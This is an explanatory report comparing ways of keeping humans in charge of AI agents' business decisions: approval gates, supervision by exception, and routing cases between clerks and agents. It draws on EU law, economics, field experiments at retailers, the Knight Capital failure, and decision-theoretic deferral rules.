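Approving every decision takes less work than approving every action. At six minutes each, 10,000 invoices a month take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time clerks. But if the agent takes 20 steps per invoice, such as opening files, searching records and sending emails, it takes 200,000 actions a month. Approving these would occupy about 21 clerks even at one minute each, so the firm would be no better off than if it processed the invoices by hand.

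Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the last being human oversight. As agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, it "becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". The report instead favours human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Other forms of oversight, such as live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted checks, can cover the rest.

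Bengio and colleagues cite four triggers for human approval from the IMDA framework: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. For the manufacturer, the €18,400 payment would count as high-stakes, and a transfer to a new foreign account would be practically irreversible. An invoice for five times a supplier's usual amount would be unusual. The finance director might also ask to see every payment to a company that a board member owns, whatever its size.

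Several products already let a person approve consequential actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details.

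The Singapore principle also includes graduated autonomy, under which a firm relaxes its approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. This makes sense if the agent's errors are frequent and independent enough to show up in its record. It's riskier if they come all at once, because an agent with a rare but disastrous fault can keep a perfect record for years and be given more autonomy than is safe. The companion report mostly collects what developers, cloud companies and governments recommend or already do. It doesn't compare losses with and without approval points, so it is better evidence that experts agree on them than of how well they work.

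### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight, and it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

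- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

An approval gate can provide some of these abilities, but so can supervision by exception with a good display and a stop button. Article 14 comes closest to dual control in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If the manufacturer applied the same rule to large payments, it would need two clerks in addition to the agent.

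According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the firm that uses the system has its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

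These rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can count as high-risk, including recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, credit scoring of individuals, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Paying suppliers, ordering stock and granting ordinary refunds aren't on the list. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness, whereas one that screens job applicants is high-risk from the start. The two agents may have almost the same design, but their legal treatment depends on where they work, what they do and whose rights they affect.

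A firm can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human approver. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. This approach avoids the circularity in the OCC's illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) adds that the draft considers how much the system actually influences decisions about employees, even if a person formally makes them.

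The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that installs a recruitment agent in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

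### What the GDPR adds

Some rules on human involvement don't apply until 2027, but others already do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A company that sends an invoice has no such right, because the GDPR protects only individuals. A customer refused a €20 refund would probably not count as significantly affected.

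A firm may still use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Unlike an approval gate, this protection may involve someone at the firm only after the software has refused the loan, and only if the applicant asks.

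Requiring a person's approval can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision that a person really makes is not solely automated. Data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that token approval isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Lawyers expect this experience to carry over to the AI Act. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that firms take cues from the GDPR when they plan human oversight.

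### Blame for failures the approver could not prevent

Critics of approval doubt that naming an approver makes anyone more accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

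One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly warns that a human overseer under the AI Act may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for the system's failures.

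Suppose a clerk in an accounts department has to approve 500 payments in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. If the agent has stopped fetching the warehouse's delivery records, the screen still looks normal and the clerk approves an overpayment. The log then shows the clerk's name next to the loss, but probably not who set the quota or who decided to leave the delivery record off the screen.

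Supporters reply that this objection applies only to badly designed approval steps. A firm can give approvers enough time, let them reject proposals without penalty, and record what they saw so that the record can be used to clear them as well as to blame them. It can also hold a senior manager responsible for the design of the approval step, much as British banks must name one for model risk. Having an approver also does not relieve the firm of liability to outsiders. Air Canada, for example, might still have been liable if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

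That answer is incomplete because it relies on the good faith of the firm, which may find it convenient to have a clerk to blame. Article 26 requires firms to give overseers authority and support, but it doesn't stop firms from disciplining a clerk for an error nobody could have seen. Approval makes someone responsible in a useful sense only if that person could have discovered that the proposal was wrong and had the power to stop it.

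### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole raised a deeper difficulty in 1997, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. In their model, a boss holds formal authority and a subordinate can propose a project. Some possible projects are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly.

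Let E be the chance that the boss learns what the projects are worth, and e the chance that the subordinate does. If the boss knows, the boss picks the best project. If only the subordinate knows, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are similar enough, because that is better on average than doing nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, even though the boss signs every decision.

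A clerk can stand in for the boss and a software agent for the subordinate. If the clerk independently knows the facts of 20 per cent of invoices and the agent knows those of 95 per cent, the clerk really decides 20 per cent of cases, even though the clerk's name is on every payment. The agent decides 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.95), and the remaining 4 per cent stay unpaid.

The model also explains why a good agent can make an approver less careful. Let B be the value of the boss's best choice, and α the share of that value that the boss can expect from the subordinate's choice. Before the cost of gathering information, the boss's expected gain is:

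E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Raising E from 0 to 1 would add (1 − α·e)·B. With a mediocre agent (e = 0.6, α = 0.9), full information is worth 46 per cent of B to the clerk's firm. With a better agent (e = 0.95, α = 0.99), it is worth about 6 per cent. There is less to gain from checking an agent's work as the agent improves, so an approver who stops looking may be acting rationally. A clerk has even less reason to look than the boss in the model, because the firm bears most of the loss.

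Supporters of approval can also use this model. Aghion and Tirole argue that keeping formal authority has a drawback: a subordinate who expects the boss to interfere puts less effort into finding good projects. Software has no such motive and will fetch the purchase order however often a clerk overrules it. A firm can also raise E where it matters most. If the clerk sees 30 large or unusual payments a day instead of 500, the clerk has time to phone the supplier about a new bank account and check the warehouse's own count. The clerk may then have real as well as formal authority over those invoices.

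European judges have also begun to look at who really makes a decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on it when refusing a loan. A lender whose staff approve almost everything an agent proposes may therefore still be subject to Article 22, even though a person signs each decision.

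## The case for letting the agent decide and having people handle exceptions

If a clerk has time to investigate only 30 payments a day, and so has real authority only over those, the firm gains little by asking the clerk to approve the rest. People who favour supervision by exception therefore want a person to see only the flagged cases. In their view, good software handles routine cases at least as well as people do, so people who routinely change its decisions tend to make them worse. They add that firms make many decisions too often or too fast for anyone to look at each one.

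*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that an average product category at the online fashion retailer Zalando contains about 39,000 products. A manager who spent one minute checking each price would need 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work, and the software recalculates the prices every week.

### Defaults, flags, samples and a way to stop

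The firm first chooses a default, which is what happens if nobody steps in. At Zalando, software forecasts the demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, then sets the discount with the highest expected profit, given a revenue target. Fixed rules cap the discount and the weekly price change. Category managers, who know the fashion trade, see the result and can cut the price further. When Huelden and colleagues studied the system, such interventions accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices.

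Zalando's managers choose for themselves where to step in, but an accounts department is more likely to use alert thresholds, which send a case to a person when some measure passes a set value. Suppose the thresholds flag 500 of the American subsidiary's 10,000 monthly invoices, including 70 of the 100 with wrong proposals that would cost $2,000 each. If a clerk catches 60 per cent of those 70 errors and each review costs the same as before, the reviews prevent losses of $84,000 for about $2,400. The net gain is about $81,600 a month, compared with about $70,000 if the clerk reviews every invoice. The residual risk is higher, at $116,000 instead of $80,000, because the clerk never sees the other 30 errors, but the firm saves more than that difference by paying for 9,500 fewer reviews.

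These results depend on how well the flags identify errors. If the flags picked invoices at random, the 500 would contain only five errors, and the gain would shrink to about $3,500. The flags also need to come from something other than the agent's own judgment, because an agent that has failed to fetch the warehouse's delivery record has no basis for reporting a problem.

A clerk checks the flags after the fact by drawing a few unflagged payments at random each day and comparing them with the original documents. If 9,500 payments contain 30 errors, a careful check of 200 a month would find at least one error in only about 47% of months. Sampling is much better at catching a fault that affects many payments. If the agent has stopped reading delivery records altogether, for example, the first few invoices in the sample should reveal it.

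Escalation rules set who receives a flagged case and how long that person has to deal with it. A changed bank account might go to a clerk who can phone the supplier, while a payment to a director's company might go to the head of finance. The payment waits until someone responds, as it would at an approval gate.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the whole system and know when to do so. For the invoice agent, this could mean a switch that cuts off its access to the bank and holds any payments already in the queue. If a clerk needs a director's permission to use the switch, the delay may last through the hour when stopping the agent would help most.

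### What happens when people override software

Most of the field evidence comes from retailers, because they make the same kind of decision thousands of times and can measure the profit. They used specialised forecasting and pricing programs, so the results are weak evidence of whether a language-model agent decides well, but they show how people use the power to overrule a good program.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had a tool that recommended which parts to remove from which stores, and its merchants could override the recommendations. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchant's decision in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability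 by 5.77 per cent. They lowered profits on parts with mature or declining sales but raised them on parts whose sales were still growing, for which the tool presumably had less sales history.

Zalando's first experiment gave a similar result on a larger scale. Its software ranked the managers' proposed price changes by their likely effect on profit margin. The researchers took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random subset for 15 days without telling the managers. On the affected products, prices rose by 30 per cent, sales fell by 65 per cent, and profit rose by 237 per cent. One reason was that managers set the same discount in every country, while the software set a different one for each.

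That experiment covered only changes that seemed bad in advance. The second ran for 13 days across about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked all changes in the treatment group. On products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the managers' changes lowered profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, although the rise could have been chance. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando, and the experiment was too short to show whether the unsold clothes later needed even bigger discounts. Still, the two experiments suggest that a firm can supervise its people by exception too, using software to let most overrides through and hold back those predicted to do harm.

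*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, 2025) reports a more recent experiment at a chain that sells car parts. Merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory program, but the program then worked out the stock itself. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average compared with full automation. One possible reason this result is the opposite of the earlier study's is that the merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the software. The two studies also differ in products and tools, so nobody can be sure.

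Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show in their web appendix that the 24 merchants changed the forecasts for roughly four in five established products, rather than only the exceptions. But the tenth of products with the highest total margins produced about 66 per cent of the gain, and the top fifth about 97 per cent. In the groups between the bottom 20 and 40 per cent, the merchants' changes reduced profit. The researchers estimate that changing forecasts for only the top 30 per cent of products would have yielded about 7 per cent more than changing them all. They found the best cut-off after seeing the results, so a firm would need to confirm it on new data. Still, the result is close to what advocates of supervision by exception would predict, and it gives a firm a concrete rule for deciding which products to flag.

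### Why private knowledge is not enough

The same appendix explains why a person who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change that the merchant makes. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is:

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), measures whether the two move together. If the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, it is negative. The merchant's changes reduce the variance only if:

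cov(ε, η) < −½·σ²(η)

So a merchant who is right more often than wrong can still make the forecast worse, because the changes add noise of their own. The changes reduce the variance of the forecast error only if their covariance with the error is negative and larger in size than half their own variance. If the changes are typically as large as the errors, the correlation between the two must be below −0.5. In the experiment, the variance of the merchants' changes was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance of the forecast error by about 1,768.

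Adjusting a forecast by hand often fails to improve it. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially if they were large. A firm could therefore ask for a reason whenever a manager wants to raise an order above the software's figure.

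People may also give their own opinion the same weight regardless of what they know. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on what they call naive advice weighting. Suppose the software wants to order 100 valves and the purchasing manager thinks 140 would be right. A manager who always averages the two numbers orders 120. That is probably too many if the manager is guessing, and too few if a customer has just phoned to ask for 40 more. In the experiments, telling people which facts the software had taken into account helped, because they could then see whether they knew anything it had not considered.

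Some overrides follow a pattern that the firm can build into the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Store managers kept moving automated orders from busy days to quiet ones. They took account of the cost of getting goods onto the shelves, which the system ignored. The researchers then developed a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. This was an analysis of existing records, not an experiment, but it suggests that a firm should study its overrides before it forbids them. Not every pattern is as sensible. In another study of store ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers kept delaying orders that the system recommended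 and rushing to place orders it had not recommended.

### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes overrule software because they have seen it make mistakes, not just because they have private knowledge. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a person, often themselves. Those who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than the person.

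The same researchers found a partial remedy in 2018. Participants were much readier to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it mattered little how far they could adjust them. This suggests that a firm could win managers over by letting them change the prices the software sets by at most a few per cent. The danger is that managers will appear to use the software while their changes undo its work.

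Customers can share this reluctance. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and a human adviser together. The advisers didn't make the advice worse, and customers followed it more often when a person had taken part, especially for riskier investments. They did so because of trust, not because the advice was better. A firm may therefore keep a person in a decision for reasons other than catching errors.

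### An experiment on handing over prices

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested whether the option to override a pricing algorithm leads people to use it, and what then happens to prices. They paired 300 participants in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam as rival firms selling an identical product. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices matched, as long as the price was no higher than 4. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. Participants played five such games, with partners redrawn before each.

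The two firms earn the most together if both charge 4, which gives each a profit of 120 per round. In simulations, the algorithm had learned to get both firms to charge 4. It opens at 4 and stays there until the rival charges something else. It then drops to 1 and returns to 4 only after a round in which both firms have charged 1. A rival who undercuts it at 3 takes all 60 customers and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the next round, for a total of 210 compared with 240 for two rounds at 4. Participants received information about the algorithm's past results and practised against it before they began.

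One group of 100 set prices by hand. A second group could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. The third group could have the algorithm suggest prices, which they were free to change in every round.

| | By hand | Full delegation | Advice with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who took the algorithm, average of five games | Not available | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price in the last game | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
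| Profit per round when both firms took the algorithm | Not applicable | 120 | 69 |

People were therefore much more willing to adopt the algorithm when they could override it, as the 2018 work would suggest, although adoption fell over time in both groups. The researchers had expected the algorithm to raise prices, and under full delegation it did in the first game. By the last game, however, prices were highest where nobody had an algorithm, because people who set prices by hand had gradually learned to keep them high.

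Under full delegation, firms that used the algorithm did badly against some rivals who set their own prices. In 44 of the 127 markets that paired the algorithm with a person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm, charged 1 to bring its price back to 4, and undercut it again. This earned the person less than cooperation would have, but it hurt the other firm more. Firms that used the algorithm earned about 21 per round against such a rival, compared with 90 against others. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants cared about beating their opponent. The firms they beat had good reason not to delegate again.

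The algorithm's plan worked only if people followed it as a whole, but participants who could override it undermined the plan by judging each price separately. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, they followed it only 50 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, they charged more 32 to 43 per cent of the time. They seem to have been trying to restore cooperation, but they delayed it, because the algorithm would not return to 4 until both firms had charged 1.

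For the firms, this supports the case against routine overrides, since they earned 120 each when both delegated fully and 69 each when both kept the override. But customers would benefit from overrides, because human interference lowered prices. The algorithm was good at keeping prices high without any agreement between the firms, which is what worries competition authorities. A firm's profit can therefore be a poor measure of whether people should have stepped in. The experiment also used a very simple market and small stakes, with average earnings of €18.61, so the effects may differ in size at real firms.

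### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Critics of supervision by exception worry less about average prices than about the times when the agent's decision goes badly wrong. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. In the best-known case, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes.

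Knight had a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. To prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, its staff wrote new code that reused an old flag, a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Orders carrying the flag then started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled, and had not tested the function again, so the server kept sending orders.

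Knight's system responded to 212 customer orders by making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

Knight's staff were supposed to be monitoring its systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that those systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The tool that displayed the firm's positions raised no alarms, so it depended entirely on someone looking at it. When staff reacted, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function there too and made the losses grow faster.

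In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. It requires controls that act before an order reaches the market and that:

- reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit;
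- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, or that look like duplicates;
- block orders that break other trading rules, and keep unauthorised people off the system.

The broker must also review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate at the last point before orders left the firm. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

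### Limits instead of more approvals

Defenders of supervision by exception reply that an approver could not have prevented this. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. If Knight had instead required approval for the 212 customer orders, a careful reviewer would have passed them all, because the fault was in how the software handled them afterwards. A working $2 million limit would have taken effect almost at once. At their average rate of growth, Knight's unwanted positions passed that amount in about a second.

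The reply is convincing about speed, but it also weakens the case for relying on people to handle exceptions. The person on the loop contributed nothing useful in those 45 minutes and then made matters worse, so Knight lacked a limit, not supervision. Supervision by exception seems to need automatic limits for any loss that can grow faster than a person can respond, and this is the main argument of people who would rather restrict an agent's powers in the first place. Limits can fail too, since the market access rule was already in force in August 2012 and Knight had a limit on paper.

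A cap on money also misses harm that builds up slowly. If the manufacturer's agent wrongly refused one in ten requests for a €20 refund, no payment would exceed the cap, and the firm's spending would fall. Only a person who read a sample of the refusals, or listened to the customers who complained, would be likely to notice.

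## The case for giving people and agents different parts of the decision

A firm that lets an agent decide by default uses its people mainly to catch the agent's mistakes. Supporters of a division of labour think this wastes what each side does well. A clerk and an agent make mistakes on different invoices and know different things, so these supporters would give each case, or each part of a case, to whichever handles it better.

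With the valve invoice, for example, the agent could compare the documents and the clerk could phone the supplier about the new bank account. When assigning a whole invoice to one of them, the firm would ask whether the clerk is likely to do better than the agent, rather than whether the invoice looks risky. Even a large and worrying invoice should stay with the agent if the clerk would be more likely to get it wrong.

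### When software should act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes an early version of this idea. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook, could open the user's calendar and draft an appointment when an email seemed to propose a meeting. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this. Horvitz then had to decide how high that probability must be before LookOut should act.

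He gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Only the differences between these values matter. Let a be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, b the loss from acting when the user doesn't, and p the probability that the user does. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

p·a > (1 − p)·b

Adding p·b to both sides and dividing by a + b gives the threshold:

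p > b/(a + b)

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent reads an email from the factory manager that may be a request for more valves. Placing an order the manager wants saves €30 of staff time, and cancelling an unwanted order costs €90. The agent should order only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the manager wants the valves (90/(90 + 30)). Actions that are cheaper to undo need less certainty. If cancelling cost €10, the threshold would be 25 per cent, and if it cost €270, the threshold would be 90 per cent.

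The agent can also ask the manager first. Suppose that interrupting the manager costs q and that the manager answers correctly. Asking is then worth p·a − q, because the agent orders only when the manager wants it to. This is better than doing nothing if p is above q/a, and better than ordering without asking if p is below 1 − q/b. If a question costs €6, the agent should do nothing when p is below 20 per cent, ask when p is between 20 and about 93 per cent, and order without asking above that. The middle range shrinks as q rises, and disappears when q reaches a·b/(a + b), or €22.50 in this example. Horvitz's version is slightly more general, because it lets the cost of a question depend on whether the user wanted the action.

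The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, while a user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help. LookOut could do less when it was less sure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

An agent that is unsure doesn't always need to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent weigh the burden of a question against how much the answer would improve its final action. An agent that can't tell which of two departments ordered the valves doesn't need to ask before paying if it would pay the same sum to the same account either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's rule to agents that run on language models, and adds the option of offering a draft that the user can reject.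 It also treats permission separately from benefits and drawbacks, so an agent that doesn't know that it has authority may ask for it but may not act, however large the expected gain.

### Sending a case to whoever should do better

Horvitz's rule deals with what the user wants. When a manufacturer receives an invoice, it usually knows that it wants to pay the right amount to the right company. It needs to know whether a person or an agent is more likely to do that.

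*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Under Chow's rule, a program answers only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ, where λ is the loss from giving no answer divided by the loss from a wrong answer. If the loss from giving no answer is a tenth of the loss from a wrong one, the program should answer when it is at least 90 per cent sure. The rule does not include who receives the case next or how well they will do.

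Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes the person's performance. A case goes to the person when:

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < agent's expected loss

If a mistake costs $2,000 whoever makes it, and the clerk's time costs $4 per invoice, passing an invoice from the agent to the clerk is justified only if the clerk's chance of error is at least 0.2 percentage points lower. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of misreading a blurred scan and the clerk a 42 per cent chance, Chow's rule would probably send it to the clerk because the agent is so unsure, but learned deferral would leave it with the agent. A sensible firm would ask the supplier for a better copy. If the agent has a 3 per cent chance of error on another invoice and the clerk 1 per cent, the clerk should take it, even though the agent is fairly reliable.

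The firm has to estimate both expected losses from past cases that record what the model decided, what the person decided and what was right. Developers can also train the model together with the router, the software that assigns cases, so that the model becomes good at the cases it will keep. But Lin and colleagues report a result by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) that common training methods based on the model's confidence can miss the best combination of model and router even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to add "defer" to the answers the model can choose.

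An agent that takes many steps also has to hand over in time. If it waits, it may learn more about whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible. Lin and colleagues conclude that a warning is useful only if it comes while the person can still change the outcome. *ReDAct* (2026) describes a system that decides at every step whether to hand over. When a small model's uncertainty about its next action is too high, a larger model works out the action from scratch. A firm could use a clerk instead of the larger model, but the clerk could not take over at every step of 10,000 invoices a month.

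### What routing could gain

Suppose 90 per cent of the American subsidiary's invoices are routine, and the agent handles these much better than the clerk does but handles the unusual 10 per cent much worse.

| Who decides | Errors on routine invoices | Errors on unusual invoices | Errors on all invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Clerk alone | 5% | 12% | 5.7% |
| Perfect routing | 2% | 12% | 3.0% |
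| Routing that misses half the unusual invoices | 2% | 21% | 3.9% |

The agent's overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 per cent. Perfect routing lowers it to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or 3.0 per cent. On 10,000 invoices a month, that is 300 errors instead of 480, and the clerk handles only 1,000 invoices. If each error costs $2,000 and each invoice takes $4 of the clerk's time, the firm saves $356,000 a month over using the agent alone. All of that gain comes from the clerk's work, even though the clerk is worse than the agent on average. Even a router that misses half the unusual invoices would save $178,000 a month.

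A router can also send routine invoices to the clerk by mistake. Let r be the share of unusual invoices that it sends to the clerk, and g the share of routine ones. The overall error rate in per cent is then:

4.8 − 1.8·r + 2.7·g

Sending the clerk all the unusual invoices lowers the error rate by 1.8 points, while sending all the routine ones raises it by 2.7. A router that finds half the unusual invoices (r = 0.5) therefore increases errors overall if it also sends more than a third of the routine ones (g > 1/3). A router that picks invoices at random (r = g) always increases errors. Any gain depends on the clerk's advantage with unusual invoices, so if the clerk also got 30 per cent of them wrong, routing could not reduce errors.

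### What has to be true for a combination to beat both

Researchers call it synergy when a person and AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. Perfect routing achieves this in the example, with an error rate of 3.0 per cent, compared with the agent's 4.8 per cent. With learned deferral, either the person or the agent decides each case, but in many firms a person sees the software's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out what synergy requires in that arrangement.

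They describe each case with three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). So 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person rightly ignored it. Assume first that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. The combination then beats the AI if, and only if:

P(101) > P(010)

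In words, when people stick to their own answer against the AI, they must be right more often than wrong. The combination beats the person if, and only if:

P(011) > P(100)

Synergy, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, requires two conditions. When people keep their own answer over the AI's, they must be right more often than wrong. When they give up their own answer for the AI's, the AI must be right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a combination that beats the AI also beats the person.

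People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100) must then each exceed P(110) − P(001), the net harm from overturning shared answers.

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The last column of the table counts the cases in which they rejected the AI's answer and kept their own.

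| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own answer: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
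| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

Only the last three show synergy. In the other four, AI advice helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by accepting it every time. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from making the corrections that could improve on it. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that a better system leaves fewer errors to correct. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four cases without synergy and less accurate in all three with it. The studies were not designed to separate these explanations, and the largest gain comes from only seven orthopaedists.

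The conditions follow from counting who was right, so a firm can't check them until it knows the right answers, and it can't use them to predict whether a new arrangement will work. But it can use them to decide what to record. For example, if an accounts department logs the clerk's own answer before showing the clerk the agent's, it can later count how often the clerk was right to disagree.

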